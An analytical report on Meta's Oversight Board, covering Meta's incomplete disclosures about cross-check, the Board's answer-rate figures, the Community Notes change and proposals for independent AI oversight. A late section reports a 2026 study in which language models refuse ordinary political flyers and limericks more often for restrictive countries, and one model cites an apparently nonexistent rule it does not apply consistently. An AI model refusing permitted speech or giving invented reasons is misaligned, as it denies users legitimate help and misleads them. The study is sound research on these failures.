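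The footballer Neymar had posted intimate images of another person without consent. According to press reports that the Board cited, the video stayed up for more than a day and received 56 million views. Meta blamed the delay on a backlog. When the Board asked about the penalty, Meta eventually disclosed that it had only removed the content, although it would normally have disabled the account. Meta later signed a deal with Neymar to stream games on Facebook.

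In its request for the opinion, Meta told the Board that it used to remove "high-severity violations" immediately. That is hard to reconcile with Neymar's video, which the Board knew about only because of the leak.

### What it meant for earlier cases

The new information probably would not have changed the ruling on Trump's suspension. Cross-check could have delayed or softened action against him before January 2021, but it did not make his posts on 6 January less dangerous. The information was more relevant to the Board's advice on political leaders. The Board recommended that the same rules apply to everyone, without knowing how far Meta's system already departed from that.

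Cross-check might also explain why Trump's page had received only one strike even though Meta had removed five of his earlier posts. The Oversight Board later came to believe that the Early Response Team could waive penalties as well as leave posts up. If that team had handled Trump's posts, it might have waived the other strikes, though nobody has confirmed this.

The effect is clearer in a case from Egypt, where a user shared an Al Jazeera post about violence in Israel and the Palestinian territories. Al Jazeera's page was on cross-check and benefited from an exception for news reporting, so its post stayed up. Meta removed the user's copy, although its rules also allowed neutral discussion, and restored it only after the Board had selected the case. The Board published its decision in the same month as the leak. If it had understood the programme better, it could have asked in that decision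 why Meta had reviewed the same material differently.

The Board also discovered that when it selected a user's appeal, Meta added that user to cross-check, which gave them special treatment. Meta's later treatment of these users was therefore poor evidence of how it treated everyone else.

In May and June 2022, an average of 35% of the content in cross-check was ineligible for appeal to the Board, so the Board's staff could not shortlist it. This content may have included some of the most widely seen posts on Meta's platforms.

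### Seventy-four questions and a missing list

The inquiry took 14 months. Meta gave the Board four briefings, and the Board reviewed "thousands" of pages of internal documents, according to The Verge Today's *Meta oversight board cross check program report recommendations* (2022). The Board held four regional workshops and received 87 public comments, 55 of them from the United States and Canada. In autumn 2021 the Board announced that it would meet Haugen.

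Meta answered 58 of the Board's 74 questions in full and 11 in part, and did not answer five. Some answers took months. In January 2022, during the inquiry, co-chair Helle Thorning-Schmidt complained publicly that Meta's answers had been unsatisfactory. According to The Star, she said the company had not explained how famous people received protection that others did not.

The 78% answer rate was lower than the 86% for the Board's decisions in 2021, yet the Board learned far more about cross-check from this inquiry than from the Trump case. It now had leaked documents, so it could ask about matters Meta had not volunteered. Better questions can easily lower an answer rate, because they are more likely to touch on things the company wants to keep private.

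The Board repeatedly asked Meta for the list of users guaranteed extra review, but Meta withheld it, saying that sharing the names would break its legal obligations on privacy. Almost five months after the first request, Meta supplied a list without names. It gave each account's type, the country and language the user had chosen, and whether Meta classed the account as "civic" or as a "partner". A quarter of the Instagram accounts had no country or language listed and belonged to neither class.

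Meta's privacy argument is much stronger for dissidents and others it had listed because they were in danger than for government ministries and large advertisers. The Board had taken legal advice and told Meta that it could reduce the privacy risks and still disclose more. Without the names, the Board could not check whether journalists in a particular country had the same protection as the officials they were writing about. The opinion does not specify whether the request for the list was among the five questions Meta did not answer or the 11 it answered only partially.

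The Board also could not find out how many accounts had technical corrections, or what could cause Meta to remove someone from the lists. When it asked whether cross-checked users received lighter penalties, Meta replied that it had no statistically significant data and knew of no research on the subject. The Board could not tell whether Meta had never studied this or had not disclosed what it knew.

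### Thirty-two recommendations

The Board asked Meta to change cross-check, not abolish it. It wanted Meta to separate users who needed protection on human rights grounds from those it protected for business reasons, and to publish the criteria for both so that users could apply to join. It also wanted Meta to publicly mark the accounts of politicians, business partners and some others on the lists. The Board said Meta should hide or remove posts that seemed severely harmful while it reviewed them, and hire enough reviewers to clear the backlog. It also asked Meta to let people appeal to the Board about all cross-checked content within the Board's remit, and to report delays and error rates.

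Meta replied on 3 March 2023. It promised to implement 11 of the 32 recommendations fully and 15 partly. It was still assessing one and would take no further action on five. The Oversight Board's *2022 Annual Report* highlighted a commitment to give more protection to journalists and human rights defenders, which addressed one of the main criticisms.

Although Meta accepted 26 of 32 recommendations at least in part, its promises of 2023 need checking one by one. It had claimed to be "implementing fully" the 2021 recommendation on cross-check, but the explanation it published left out the criteria the Board had asked for. The list-based review survived, and Meta renamed it "Secondary Sensitive Entity Review" in April 2024.

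### What could have caught the omission

An answer rate does not reflect omissions that the Board's staff do not know about. They would have needed another source to discover that Meta's description of cross-check left out the programme's scale and failures. Meta's claim about a "small number of decisions" did not affect the rate, because Meta made it in reply to a recommendation rather than a question.

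A right to search Meta's documents, which the Board does not have, would have given it such a source. The 2019 review already existed when the Board took up the Trump case, and anyone who read it would have known that the public description of cross-check was wrong. Meta agreed to share documents about cross-check only after the Wall Street Journal had reported on them, and its request for the opinion excluded documents subject to attorney–client privilege.

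That exclusion could have covered the most important document, the 2019 review, which someone at Meta had marked as privileged. Marking a document as privileged does not prove that it contains legal advice, but the Board cannot ask a judge to decide. Even with a formal right to documents, the Board might therefore not have obtained the review unless someone independent could examine Meta's claims of privilege. Meta would have found it harder to withhold other records, such as the lists themselves, on that ground.

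Interviews might have worked better. Before September 2020 most Meta employees could add a user to the lists, so more than a few executives must have known about the programme. If the Board's staff had spoken privately to several people who ran or used cross-check, one of them would probably have mentioned its size. The Board can invite former employees to talk, as it did with Haugen, but it cannot choose who briefs it or require current employees to attend.

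The Board also has no power to stop Meta from dismissing or suing an employee who brings it documents, so an employee with evidence has good reason to go elsewhere. Sharma reported that Haugen took her documents to the press, Congress and the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator. When that happens, the Board depends on what a journalist decides to publish and when. In this case the story appeared too late for the Trump ruling.

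Leaks are also an unreliable way to correct an overseer's records. Meta argued that some of the Wall Street Journal's figures came from informal analysis of individual cases and did not meet its usual standard for publication. The Board could not tell from the leak alone whether Meta was right, and asked to see the research. But the Board did learn from the leak what to ask for, which it had not known in the Trump case.

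The Board cannot fine Meta for a misleading answer, but it can publish a finding. In October 2021 this helped produce documents, an admission and a promise from Meta to volunteer more context. Meta was already under heavy public pressure, and the same finding might have achieved much less without it. Meta's answer in the Trump case was incomplete but not clearly false. To fine Meta fairly for such an omission, the rules would first have to require it to disclose important facts that nobody had asked about.

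Meta later became more open about cross-check. In a decision about a news outlet's post, reproduced by the legal database CYRILLA, the Board could report that the outlet's page had once been on cross-check but was not when Meta reviewed the post. The Trump referral had lacked this kind of context. By then, though, the Board knew about the programme and would have noticed if Meta had left it out.

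The Board needs someone to look inside Meta for programmes the Board doesn't know about, without waiting for a leak. In the opinion, it argued that internal audits "without external oversight" fall short, and that the Board or another outside party should audit systems like cross-check. It said Meta could protect privacy by removing names and combining data. But the Board did not include an external audit in its 32 numbered recommendations. In the last one, it asked only for a way for outside researchers to obtain non-public data. Meta has to reply publicly to recommendations, but it could answer all 32 without saying whether it would allow an external audit.

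## Community Notes, 2025–2026, and how refusals are reported now

After the cross-check affair, Meta promised to volunteer more context about the Board's cases, and the Board promised to report on whether it did. Neither promise covered policy changes that Meta made outside a case. In January 2025 Meta made several at once, including an end to fact-checking in the United States, and the Board had no say beforehand. The Board could not have foreseen these changes from any count of unanswered questions, although for a time it published quite detailed counts.

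### Question counts after 2021

In 2022 the Board published 12 decisions and its first two policy advisory opinions, and sent Meta 356 questions about them. The year's total in this table is the sum of the Board's four quarterly figures.

| Published | Questions | Answered | Partly answered | Not answered | Answer rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–March 2022 | 62 | 53 | 8 | 1 | 85% |
| April–June 2022 | 59 | 51 | 7 | 1 | 86% |
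| July–September 2022 | 60 | 54 | 5 | 1 | 90% |
| October–December 2022 | 175 | 148 | 17 | 10 | 85% |
| Whole of 2022 | 356 | 306 | 37 | 13 | 86% |
| January–March 2023 | 56 | 53 | 3 | 0 | 95% |

Meta's answer rate was the same in 2022 as in 2021. The share of questions it left unanswered fell from 6% to 4%, but the share it answered only partially rose from 8% to 10%.

The comparison is slightly unfair to Meta, because the Board published no policy advisory opinions in 2021. Meta answered 89% of the 2022 questions about individual cases, a small improvement, and 77 of the 100 questions for the two opinions.

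Meta fully answered a smaller share of the questions for the opinion on sharing private home addresses than for the one on cross-check, though the subject was much less embarrassing for the company. The Oversight Board's *Q1 2022 transparency report* lists 26 questions about home addresses, of which Meta fully answered 19, or 73%. The rate was 78% for cross-check and 98% for the "shaheed" opinion two years later. With so few opinions, it is hard to say why the rates differ so much, but they probably depend a good deal on how many of the staff's questions require Meta to compile new figures.

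Meta's lowest rate of full answers for any single case in 2022 concerned a post by a regional government ministry in Ethiopia. The post called for killing soldiers who did not surrender, and Meta removed it. The Oversight Board's *Q4 2022 transparency report* records 20 questions about the case, of which Meta answered 14 fully and six partially. The partial answers concerned Meta's approach to moderation in armed conflicts, its restrictions on accounts and its use of cross-check. Because Meta left no question unanswered, a reader looking only for refusals would have thought it had been completely open.

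The same problem affects the best quarter, the first of 2023. Meta answered 53 of 56 questions and left none unanswered, according to the Oversight Board's *Q1 2023 transparency report*. In announcing the report, the Board called this the highest share since it began keeping the figure. It was about a fifth of a percentage point higher than the share in the last quarter of 2021.

All three partial answers that quarter came from a case about "marg bar Khamenei", an Iranian protest slogan that literally means "death to Khamenei". The Board had asked how accurately Meta enforced its rules on violence in Farsi, how often versions of the slogan appeared, and how often Meta automatically closed appeals in Farsi compared with English. These were probably the most important of the 56 questions for an Iranian whose post Meta had wrongly removed.

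The Board's staff could partly fill one of these gaps by counting public posts. They compared posts from the same pages, groups and accounts before and after Meta began to allow the slogan, and the Board reported a rise of 28.75% on Instagram. The Board thought it "highly likely" that Meta's change had caused the rise, because the rise was statistically significant. But significance only makes chance an unlikely explanation, and the news could also have caused the rise, as with the later rise in the use of "shaheed".

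More recent totals of the Board's questions to Meta are harder to find. The online summaries of the Oversight Board's *Q2 2023 Transparency Report* and *H2 2023 Transparency Report* do not mention the questions, which may only mean that the Board no longer thought the figure worth highlighting. The Board had moved from quarterly to twice-yearly reports by the time of the H2 report. Its annual report for 2024 gives no total either.

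The Board published a count in its "shaheed" opinion in March 2024. A count like that lets readers check one piece of work, but they need a regular total calculated the same way each time to tell whether Meta is becoming more or less open.

### Thirteen unanswered questions

The Board described eight of the 13 questions that Meta left unanswered in 2022. The table draws on the Board's *Q2 2022 transparency report* and *Q3 2022 transparency report*.

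| Case or opinion | What the Board asked for | Meta's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Private home addresses | How often Meta acts on posts flagged for privacy violations under a different policy | Not technically feasible |
| A cartoon about Serbs in Knin, Croatia | The data Meta uses to predict how many times people will view a post | It would take several teams at least six weeks |
| A news report mentioning the Taliban | How much content software removed under the policy on dangerous organisations, and how much human reviewers removed | Meta could not verify the figures in time |
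| A video after an attack on a church in Nigeria | The share of user reports in Sub-Saharan Africa that Meta closes without review | Meta was unable to answer |
| UK drill music (three questions) | Figures on police requests, the share that led to removals, and copies of the requests in this case | None reported |
| A video of sexual harassment in India | Meta's human rights impact assessment for India | Security risks |
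| Cross-check (five questions) | Not listed | Not listed |

In four of these cases, Meta did not have the figures or could not produce them in time. The Board counted those questions as unanswered, as it had in 2021.

The Oversight Board was fairly happy with how Meta handled the question about the Knin cartoon, because the company explained the difficulty and was open to finding ways to supply such data in future. But six weeks is less than half of the 90 days the Board aims to take over a case, and this one took 94. If the staff had asked at the start and Meta had begun work immediately, the Board might have had the data before it ruled. The Taliban case took 128 days, so the "time available" for verifying figures was presumably much shorter than the case.

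The drill case is harder to classify. London's Metropolitan Police had asked Meta to review a clip of drill, a style of rap, on Instagram, and Meta removed it. The Board wanted to know how often the police made such requests and how often Meta complied. Meta declined to provide the figures or copies of the requests, but information could also be sought from the police. The Board attributed part of the case's delay to the time the police took to respond to a freedom of information request. This route exists only because the police, unlike Meta, are a public body with a legal duty to respond to such requests.

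The Board then recommended that Meta set up a standard system for receiving requests from governments and publish data on them. In its summary for the second half of 2023, the Board reported that Meta had a new system for tracking requests, which the company said would help it report on them. This suggests that Meta may not have had orderly records when it declined the questions in 2022. If so, it declined partly because it lacked the data, and the Board could not tell this from outside.

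There is no such doubt about the India assessment, since Meta had it and would not share it. Meta's security concern may have been genuine, because such an assessment can expose local staff or the people who spoke to its researchers. But a redacted version would have removed much of that risk, and the Board would at least have learned what Meta already knew about its effects in India.

### What the count leaves out

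In the drill case, the Board also asked Meta to refer the original content to it. Meta refused, but this refusal does not appear in the figures. The Board mentioned it only in a footnote about delays, since it had requested a referral and not asked a question. Earlier that year, Meta had also excluded a shortlisted case relating to Thailand, citing its legal obligations there, and this did not lower Meta's answer rate either.

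The count also excludes information that Meta volunteers. Throughout 2022 the Board reported that Meta was keeping its promise to provide more context. Case files contained fuller histories of what Meta's systems and reviewers had done. Meta explained its strikes, its safeguards against mistakes, and its media matching banks, which are collections of images that its software automatically finds and removes. By the end of the year it had also described how it sorts countries into tiers.

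The Oversight Board's one complaint was that when Meta accepted that it had made a mistake, it used its submission to defend the corrected decision and said little about how it had reached the first one. The Board already agreed that the first decision was wrong. To stop Meta from repeating the mistake, the Board needed to know what had caused it.

The Board received some information only after it had finished its cross-check inquiry. During the inquiry, it could not find out how many accounts had "technical corrections", which blocked particular penalties. The Board's summary for the second quarter of 2023 reported that the list had shrunk by 55%. Meta also said it had cleared its backlog and that 90% of review jobs took 96% less time than in the second half of 2022. These are large improvements if the figures are right, but a percentage does not show how many accounts remain on the list,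 and the 10% of jobs excluded from the review-time figure could easily include the slowest.

In January 2023 Meta decided to let Donald Trump back onto Facebook and Instagram. The Oversight Board asked for a briefing after the decision and received one in confidence. It concluded that Meta had broadly followed its 2021 advice, and urged the company to explain such decisions more fully in public. But the Board could only comment on a decision Meta had already made, and because the briefing was confidential, outsiders have to rely on the Board's judgment that Meta's reasoning was sound.

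### From fact-checkers to Community Notes

Meta has sometimes asked the Oversight Board for an opinion before making a change. In July 2022 it asked whether to keep removing false claims about COVID-19. According to the Board, the alternatives Meta put forward were showing the claims to fewer people, sending them to independent fact-checkers, or adding labels with links to reliable information. The Board received 181 public comments and published its opinion in the second quarter of 2023, at least eight months after the request.

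The process was slow but had some effect. According to the Oversight Board, Meta committed to fully or partly carrying out more than three-quarters of the 17 recommendations that still applied. Meta, which had until then insisted on a single global policy, also agreed to assess whether it could treat countries differently.

In January 2025 Meta announced, without asking the Board for advice, that it would end fact-checking by outside organisations in the United States. It also relaxed its rules on subjects such as immigration and gender, and said its automated systems would concentrate on the most serious violations. It replaced the fact-checkers with Community Notes, which lets users write short corrections to other people's posts. A note appears only if contributors who usually disagree with one another rate it as helpful. The change affected how Meta handled false claims of every kind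 in the United States. The Board had previously spent most of a year advising Meta on false claims about a single disease.

Meta did not break any promise about answering questions by doing this, because no case before the Board was about whether fact-checking should continue. A company also has to be able to change its policies faster than a process as long as the COVID-19 opinion would allow. But Meta could have told the Board in confidence a few weeks ahead and asked for a quick reaction instead of a full opinion.

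The Board had to respond through its existing cases. In April 2025, more than three months after the announcement, it criticised Meta for acting hastily and recommended that the company assess how well Community Notes worked compared with fact-checking. That advice would have been more useful the previous December, when Meta could still have run the two side by side.

In November 2025 Meta did request an opinion, but only on what it should consider when deciding whether to exclude any countries from an expansion of Community Notes beyond the United States. It did not ask whether notes were a good replacement for fact-checkers.

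In its March 2026 opinion, the Board warned of the human rights risks of expanding Community Notes worldwide. Meta had told the Board that there was only limited data from the US trial, so the Board had to write criteria for country selection without good evidence of how the notes had worked in the only country where Meta had introduced them.

Some criteria do not need such evidence. People who correct official claims in a country where the government jails its critics may be in danger however well the software works. But the Board could not work out from general human rights research how many contributors a country needs, or whether the system works in a society split along several ethnic or religious lines. It would have needed to know what share of proposed notes appeared, how long they took to appear, and how both figures varied by language.

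The delay matters as much as the quality of the notes. If a note appears a day after a false post, and the post has already received 80% of its views, even a perfect note would be there for only the remaining 20%. If agreement takes twice as long in a smaller country with fewer contributors, the notes might have almost no effect there. Only Meta could measure this, and the American results would have been the natural place to start.

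The lack of data may have been innocent, because the scheme was still new when Meta made its request. But Meta decided when to start the trial, what to measure and when to ask for advice, so it could have collected more results first. The Board had also met this problem before, with Farsi, with Sub-Saharan Africa and with the word "shaheed". Each time, it wanted to know how well Meta's systems worked in a particular language or region and did not get a full answer. An opinion on which countries should have Community Notes depends almost entirely on that kind of information.

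### Refusal, missing data and lack of consultation

When Meta refuses to answer a question, the Board at least knows there is something to pursue, if necessary through another source, as with the police. Missing data is often worse, because the Board cannot get a figure that Meta never collected. When Meta makes a change without consulting the Board, the staff have no reason to ask about it until it is too late to influence the decision.

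| What happened | Example | How it appears in the Board's count |
|---|---|---|
| Meta refused to share something it had | The assessment for India | Not answered |
| Meta could not produce the figures in time | The Knin cartoon | Not answered |
| Meta gave part of the information | Accuracy in Farsi | Partly answered |
| Meta acted without consulting the Board | The end of US fact-checking | It does not appear |

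Meta's statement about the American trial could fall under almost any heading, depending on what the staff asked and what else Meta said, though the Board would have known equally little in each case. If the staff had asked how the notes had performed, they might have counted a reply that Meta had little data as no answer, as they did with missing figures in 2022. If Meta had added a few early results, they might have counted the reply as a partial answer. If they had asked only whether Meta had data, "not much" would have been a full answer.

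Even a careful count of Meta's answers to the Board's questions would not have recorded the lack of consultation in January 2025. Meta could have answered every question the Board sent that winter and earned a rate of 100% during the months when it was changing its rules the most. To prevent this, the Board would need a right to notice of major changes, with enough time to comment before they take effect, because more staff or better questions would not be enough.

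Advance notice would not have helped with the "No Kings" account, because Meta could not have announced a mistake beforehand. When the co-chairs complained in October 2026 that it was unclear why Meta had taken so long to restore the account, they needed a prompt explanation. But the Board's quarterly figures covered only questions about its published decisions and opinions, so Meta could ignore a complaint made in a public statement without lowering its answer rate.

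## The Board's own work on AI companies, 2025–2026

In July 2026 the Board published research on how often ten large language models, the systems that generate text in chatbots and many other products, refused requests to criticise governments. Any paying customer can run such a test, so the Board needed neither answers from Meta nor the cooperation of the companies that built the models. The Board was also looking for work beyond Meta, and two of its Members had just published an article urging AI companies to accept independent oversight.

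### How the Board tested the models

The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) grew out of its cases about government pressure on social media. Board Member Nic Suzor led the work with Elsa Meany, the deputy head of policy, and Jacob Silver, who leads on AI and automation. They tested two models each from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google and OpenAI, and one each from Meta and xAI.

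The team chose ten places. Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities. Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States either have no such laws or hardly ever enforce them. In each place the team picked four targets: a high office, a named leader, a governing institution or party, and the government as a whole. Each model then received seven requests about each target:

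- Two were for critical material, namely a protest flyer and a satirical limerick.
- Three were for a yes-or-no opinion on whether the target had done a good job, whether to support it, and whether there were good reasons to join a protest against it.
- Two involved violence: an argument that violence against the target was justified, and a satirical limerick depicting or endorsing it.

The team sent each request five times in March 2026, all in English, for a total of 14,000. After technical failures, it had 13,524 responses. It used developer interfaces, from an internet address in Australia, and switched off the cloud providers' additional safety filters.

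Reviewers labelled 1,090 of the responses by hand, and the team used these to build software that classified the rest as refusals or compliance. A flyer that praised its target counted as a refusal, as did an opinion that gave both sides without answering yes or no. On 390 new responses, the software agreed with human reviewers 97% of the time, so scoring errors are unlikely to explain the results.

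### Twice as many refusals

The models refused 34% of requests for flyers and limericks about the restrictive places and 14% of those about the permissive ones. The other requests showed no such gap. The models refused 41% of opinion requests for both groups and more than 90% of requests involving violence.

Refusal rates differ greatly between models, which the average does not reflect. The table lists refusals of flyers and limericks for the eight models whose rates the Board stated.

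| Model | Company | Permissive places | Restrictive places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Anthropic | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Google | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | xAI | 0% | 0% |

Google's two Gemini models were near opposite ends of the range, differing by 30 percentage points on the restrictive places. A company's general attitude to political speech therefore cannot fully explain the differences between models.

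Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a flyer against China's president, Xi Jinping, and produced all five against Donald Trump. When it refused one request about Turkey's president, it cited a rule against such material on "any political figure, regardless of country", but it did not apply that rule to Trump.

When models gave opinions, they recommended supporting permissive governments more often than restrictive ones, but they also advised against protest more often in restrictive places. Of 232 responses that advised against protest in restrictive places, 57% mentioned "risk", compared with 12% of 145 for permissive places. Much of this advice looks like caution about the user's safety rather than sympathy for the government. That explanation fits DeepSeek-V3 less well, since all 60 of its opinions about China were favourable.

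### Weak points in the study

The study is less precise than its total of 13,524 requests suggests. Only about 4,000 of the requests were for flyers and limericks, and the comparison between legal systems depends on just ten places. In the Board's statistical model, which allows for differences between AI models, places and targets, the odds of refusal were 8.6 times higher for the restrictive group, with a confidence interval from 2.75 to 27.1. The gap is very probably real, but its size is uncertain.

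The legal explanation also fits two of the ten places badly. Taiwan strongly protects speech but had the fifth-highest refusal rate, above at least one of the restrictive places. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 47.5% of the requests about Taiwan and 7.5% of those about the other four permissive places. Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick produced every flyer requested against Turkey's president, although Turkey enforces the laws in question. The models may be reacting to topics that developers or news outlets treat as sensitive. These topics often, but not always, coincide with restrictive laws.

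The flyer request was also flawed because it began by stating that there was a protest in the country concerned. A model could reasonably assume that the user would hand out the flyer in Thailand or Saudi Arabia and might go to prison for it. The Board nevertheless argued that people planning a protest in Brisbane against events in China might get less help. That is plausible, but the team did not test it by asking for a flyer for a protest in Brisbane. The limericks avoid this problem, and most models refused them less often than flyers.

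The study tested the underlying models, not the chatbots that companies build on them with added instructions and filters. The Board acknowledges this, along with its choice to test only in English. The study therefore cannot estimate how often a chatbot would refuse a request from an ordinary user in Bangkok or Brisbane.

The report also contains a mistake in a table on Taiwan that could mislead readers about particular companies. The table shows Gemini 3 Flash refusing a quarter of the requests, but in the main results it refused none about any place. The numbers seem to be in roughly alphabetical order by model, but the labels are in a different order. Putting the labels in alphabetical order reproduces the rates in the main text, so the data are probably sound and the 25% belongs to DeepSeek-V3. The appendix also dates the release of GPT-5 mini to July 2024, over a year before the date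 in the model's name.

The Board commissioned a review from Duco Advisors, one of the firms it had paid to help with the "shaheed" opinion. Duco may have reviewed the work rigorously, but a firm that had not worked for the Board before would have been a more convincing reviewer. The Board also disclosed its funding from Meta, which competes with the other five developers, and stated that Meta had no role in the research. Meta's own model had one of the wider gaps, which supports that statement.

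### Why a model refuses

The Board could show that Claude Sonnet 4 refused some requests far more often than others, but not why. Developers first train a model on huge amounts of text, then adjust its behaviour with further training, and may add instructions when they put it into use. Any of these stages could make a model reluctant to mock the king of Thailand, and the developer might have intended this or not noticed it.

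Gemini 3 Pro attributed one refusal to Thailand's lèse-majesté laws, which forbid insulting the monarchy, but a model can generate a plausible reason unrelated to what produced its answer. The Board warned that such explanations are unreliable and may mislead users further. It suggested that weak differences might come from the training text and consistent ones from later adjustments. This is a reasonable guess, but the Board could not check it.

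Outsiders can narrow down the possible causes with better experiments. They could set the protest in a safe country, tell the model that the user lives there, or invent a country with the same laws as Thailand. If models refused less often when the protest was in Brisbane, concern for the user's safety would be the likelier cause. When developers publish a model's underlying files, as DeepSeek and Meta did for those in the study, researchers can sometimes compare versions from before and after the later training.

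According to Fortune (2026), a peer-reviewed study in *Nature* found that Chinese state-controlled media gets into training data and can influence how models answer questions about China. Researchers also found that GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave answers friendlier to Beijing in Chinese than in English. These findings make an accidental cause more credible for some of the Board's results and suggest that testing only in English may have understated the problem, at least for China.

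But outside testing cannot reveal whether a government asked a company to change a model, what the company told the people who rated the model's answers, or whether its staff had already noticed the pattern and decided to leave it. Finding out requires asking the company or reading its records. The Board recommended that AI companies publish government requests that affect their models and tell users when a legal restriction has influenced an answer. Meta has to reply to the recommendations, but the other five developers can ignore them.

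The Associated Press reported in Fortune (2026) that it had asked several AI companies to respond to the study, but no substantive public reply from any of them has emerged. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, published a comment urging free-speech advocates to take the findings seriously. The comment also praised the Board's restraint about causes, in contrast to the US Federal Trade Commission's premise that AI companies may distort answers for undisclosed ideological ends.

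### Looking for other clients

The Board would have more influence over AI companies if they hired it. Its supporters had hoped that other social media companies would follow Meta, but none had done so when the Board published *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, a review of its first five years. In the review, the Board said it was ready to work with companies around the world, but acknowledged that it "never gets as much access or influence as it would like" from Meta, the only company it oversees.

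In *Why Don't All Tech Companies Have Independent Oversight?*, the Oversight Board urged every platform to accept "some form of independent oversight". Companies could do that by creating or hiring a body other than the Board. After a year of talks, there is no public sign yet that they are any closer to choosing the Board.

The Board began discussing the idea with Meta in autumn 2025, Engadget reported the following April in *Meta isn’t setting its Oversight Board free just yet*. Meta would have to approve changes to the Board's legal documents before the Board could work for other companies. Carozza told Engadget in December 2025 that the Board had held "really preliminary" discussions with AI companies, which he did not name.

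Meta had not indicated whether it would agree. The article's opening, reproduced in GigaLaw's *Meta's Oversight Board Considering Changes Based on AI*, said more strongly that Meta had "thus far declined to move forward". Together, the two descriptions suggest that Meta was delaying but had not formally refused. This is odd because Platformer had reported that Meta had long encouraged the Board to find other funding.

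Meta may have good reasons to hesitate. The Board's staff have seen confidential information about how Meta's systems work, and they would be advising its competitors. Meta might also not want money it gave for oversight of Facebook to subsidise oversight of another company's chatbot. The parties could address both concerns with separate teams and accounts. The Trust's separate appeals body already works beyond Meta's platforms, so a body for AI would have some precedent.

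The renewed funding of May 2026 did not resolve this. Carozza wrote that the money would help Meta with "its most consequential content decisions" and the problems behind them. In July, *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression* (Bell, 2026) described the Board as trying to extend its influence beyond Meta. On 1 October, the Board addressed AI developers directly in an open letter, *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right* (Oversight Board, 2026). As of December 2026, no AI company appeared to have hired the Board, and Meta had not publicly agreed to change the documents.

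### The proposal by Yoshino and Lemos

Nine days before the study came out, two Members responded to an essay by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who had called for both legislation and self-governance. The two were Kenji Yoshino, a professor of constitutional law at New York University, and Ronaldo Lemos, a Brazilian technology lawyer. In *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, Yoshino and Lemos (2026) agreed that laws are necessary but argued that legislators will always be slower than the technology, so AI companies need to build an outside institution that can respond sooner.

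They want the overseers to be independent of the company and to come from many parts of the world. The overseers should make some decisions that bind the company, choose their own successors, and have money the company cannot take back. They should judge the company by standards it cannot rewrite when they become inconvenient, such as international human rights law or a published commitment. The public should be able to read the decisions, see how the overseers reached them, and find out what the company did in response.

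Yoshino and Lemos gave Anthropic credit for its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body whose appointees hold a majority on the company's board of directors. But they complained that the trust's governing agreement is secret, that its trustees serve only one-year terms, and that shareholders have poorly understood powers to override it. These criticisms are fair. Meta's Board is easier to study because anyone can read the agreement that governs the Board's own Trust, including the clauses that favour Meta.

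The Board itself did not fully pass their test in 2023, when Meta still helped to choose its Members. Their requirement of "irrevocable funding" is also too weak, because an AI company could copy the Board's trust exactly and still close its overseer by ending its payments after three years. A stronger requirement would specify how many years of funding the overseer must always hold and who pays if the company stops.

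Yoshino and Lemos cited as evidence of success that Meta has adopted roughly 75% of the Board's recommendations in whole or in part, but that is more than twice the share the Board's own data team had confirmed by August 2025.

Meta's response to the Board on AI-generated content has been particularly weak. In September 2026 the Board ruled on two AI-generated videos that attacked women, one of them a Scottish politician, and called Meta's rules for such content fundamentally inadequate. Engadget's *Oversight Board says Meta's rules for AI deepfakes* reported that Meta had made few changes to its AI labels and not agreed to many of the Board's recent recommendations about them.

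### What their list leaves out

Yoshino and Lemos end with a list of features that an overseer should have "at a minimum". Besides irrevocable funding, these include global representation, published decisions with reasons, and members who serve fixed, staggered terms and whom the company can remove only for cause. The overseer should have a defined but adaptable remit and a duty to act. It should distinguish binding decisions from advice, and the company should have to respond publicly to both. The list includes neither a research staff nor a right to information from the company.

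They may have thought both were obvious, since a body with enough money can hire people and it is hard to write a reasoned decision without facts. The omission would also matter little if the overseer only heard users' complaints about particular answers. A user could submit the conversation, and the panel could compare it with the company's published rules, much as the Board compares a post with Meta's rules.

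But Yoshino and Lemos want much more than a complaints panel. They refer to cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, biological weapons and autonomous systems that escape democratic control, and want accountability for the design of AI "before, not after, a catastrophe occurs". In *How to Design an AI Ethics Board*, which treats Meta's Oversight Board as an existing example, Schuett is also concerned with dangerous abilities that might emerge as models grow. Users cannot appeal against a model that the company has not released. To judge whether releasing it is safe, the overseers would need the company's own test results and people who can assess the quality of those tests.

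Their third component, transparency, does not fill this gap, because it only requires the overseers to publish their decisions and the company to publish its response. A company could comply fully while its overseers ruled on a summary that left out the worst results. Binding decisions do not ensure access either, since Meta has left questions from the Board unanswered.

A right to information would be of little use without staff. During the cross-check inquiry, the Board received thousands of pages from Meta, far more than part-time Members with other careers could analyse on their own. Staff can do some work without such a right. In the July study, a Member and a small team found a pattern that the developers had not publicly explained, but they could not discover its cause. Both staff and a right to information should therefore be added to the argument's list.

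### Nossel and the constitution for Claude

Suzanne Nossel, another Member, has criticised the constitution Anthropic published for its Claude models. The document sets out the principles the company wants Claude to follow. According to Yoshino and Lemos, she objects that it has no enforcement mechanism and does not recognise the rights of Claude's users.

Anthropic could reply that it uses the constitution in training, so the document does affect how Claude behaves. But that leaves the company to judge whether the training worked. If Claude refuses to write a flyer and cites a rule that doesn't seem to exist, as Claude Sonnet 4 did in the Board's study, the user cannot appeal to anyone independent. Nossel's criticism is sound on this point, and it applies equally to a developer that has no constitution.

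It is less clear how enforcement would work. Meta can give a user a remedy by restoring a post, but a model generates each answer anew. Claude Sonnet 4 produced a flyer against Japan's then prime minister in response to three of five identically worded requests and refused the other two. An order to answer one refused request would barely help that user, who could have tried again, and would not help the next user.

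A useful ruling would have to concern the model's general behaviour. For example, an overseer could order a developer to bring its refusal rates for different countries within a few percentage points of each other and test the result. Under the Board's rules, such a broad change would nearly always be only a recommendation. If AI companies copied the Board's division between binding decisions and advice, the binding decisions would probably hardly matter.

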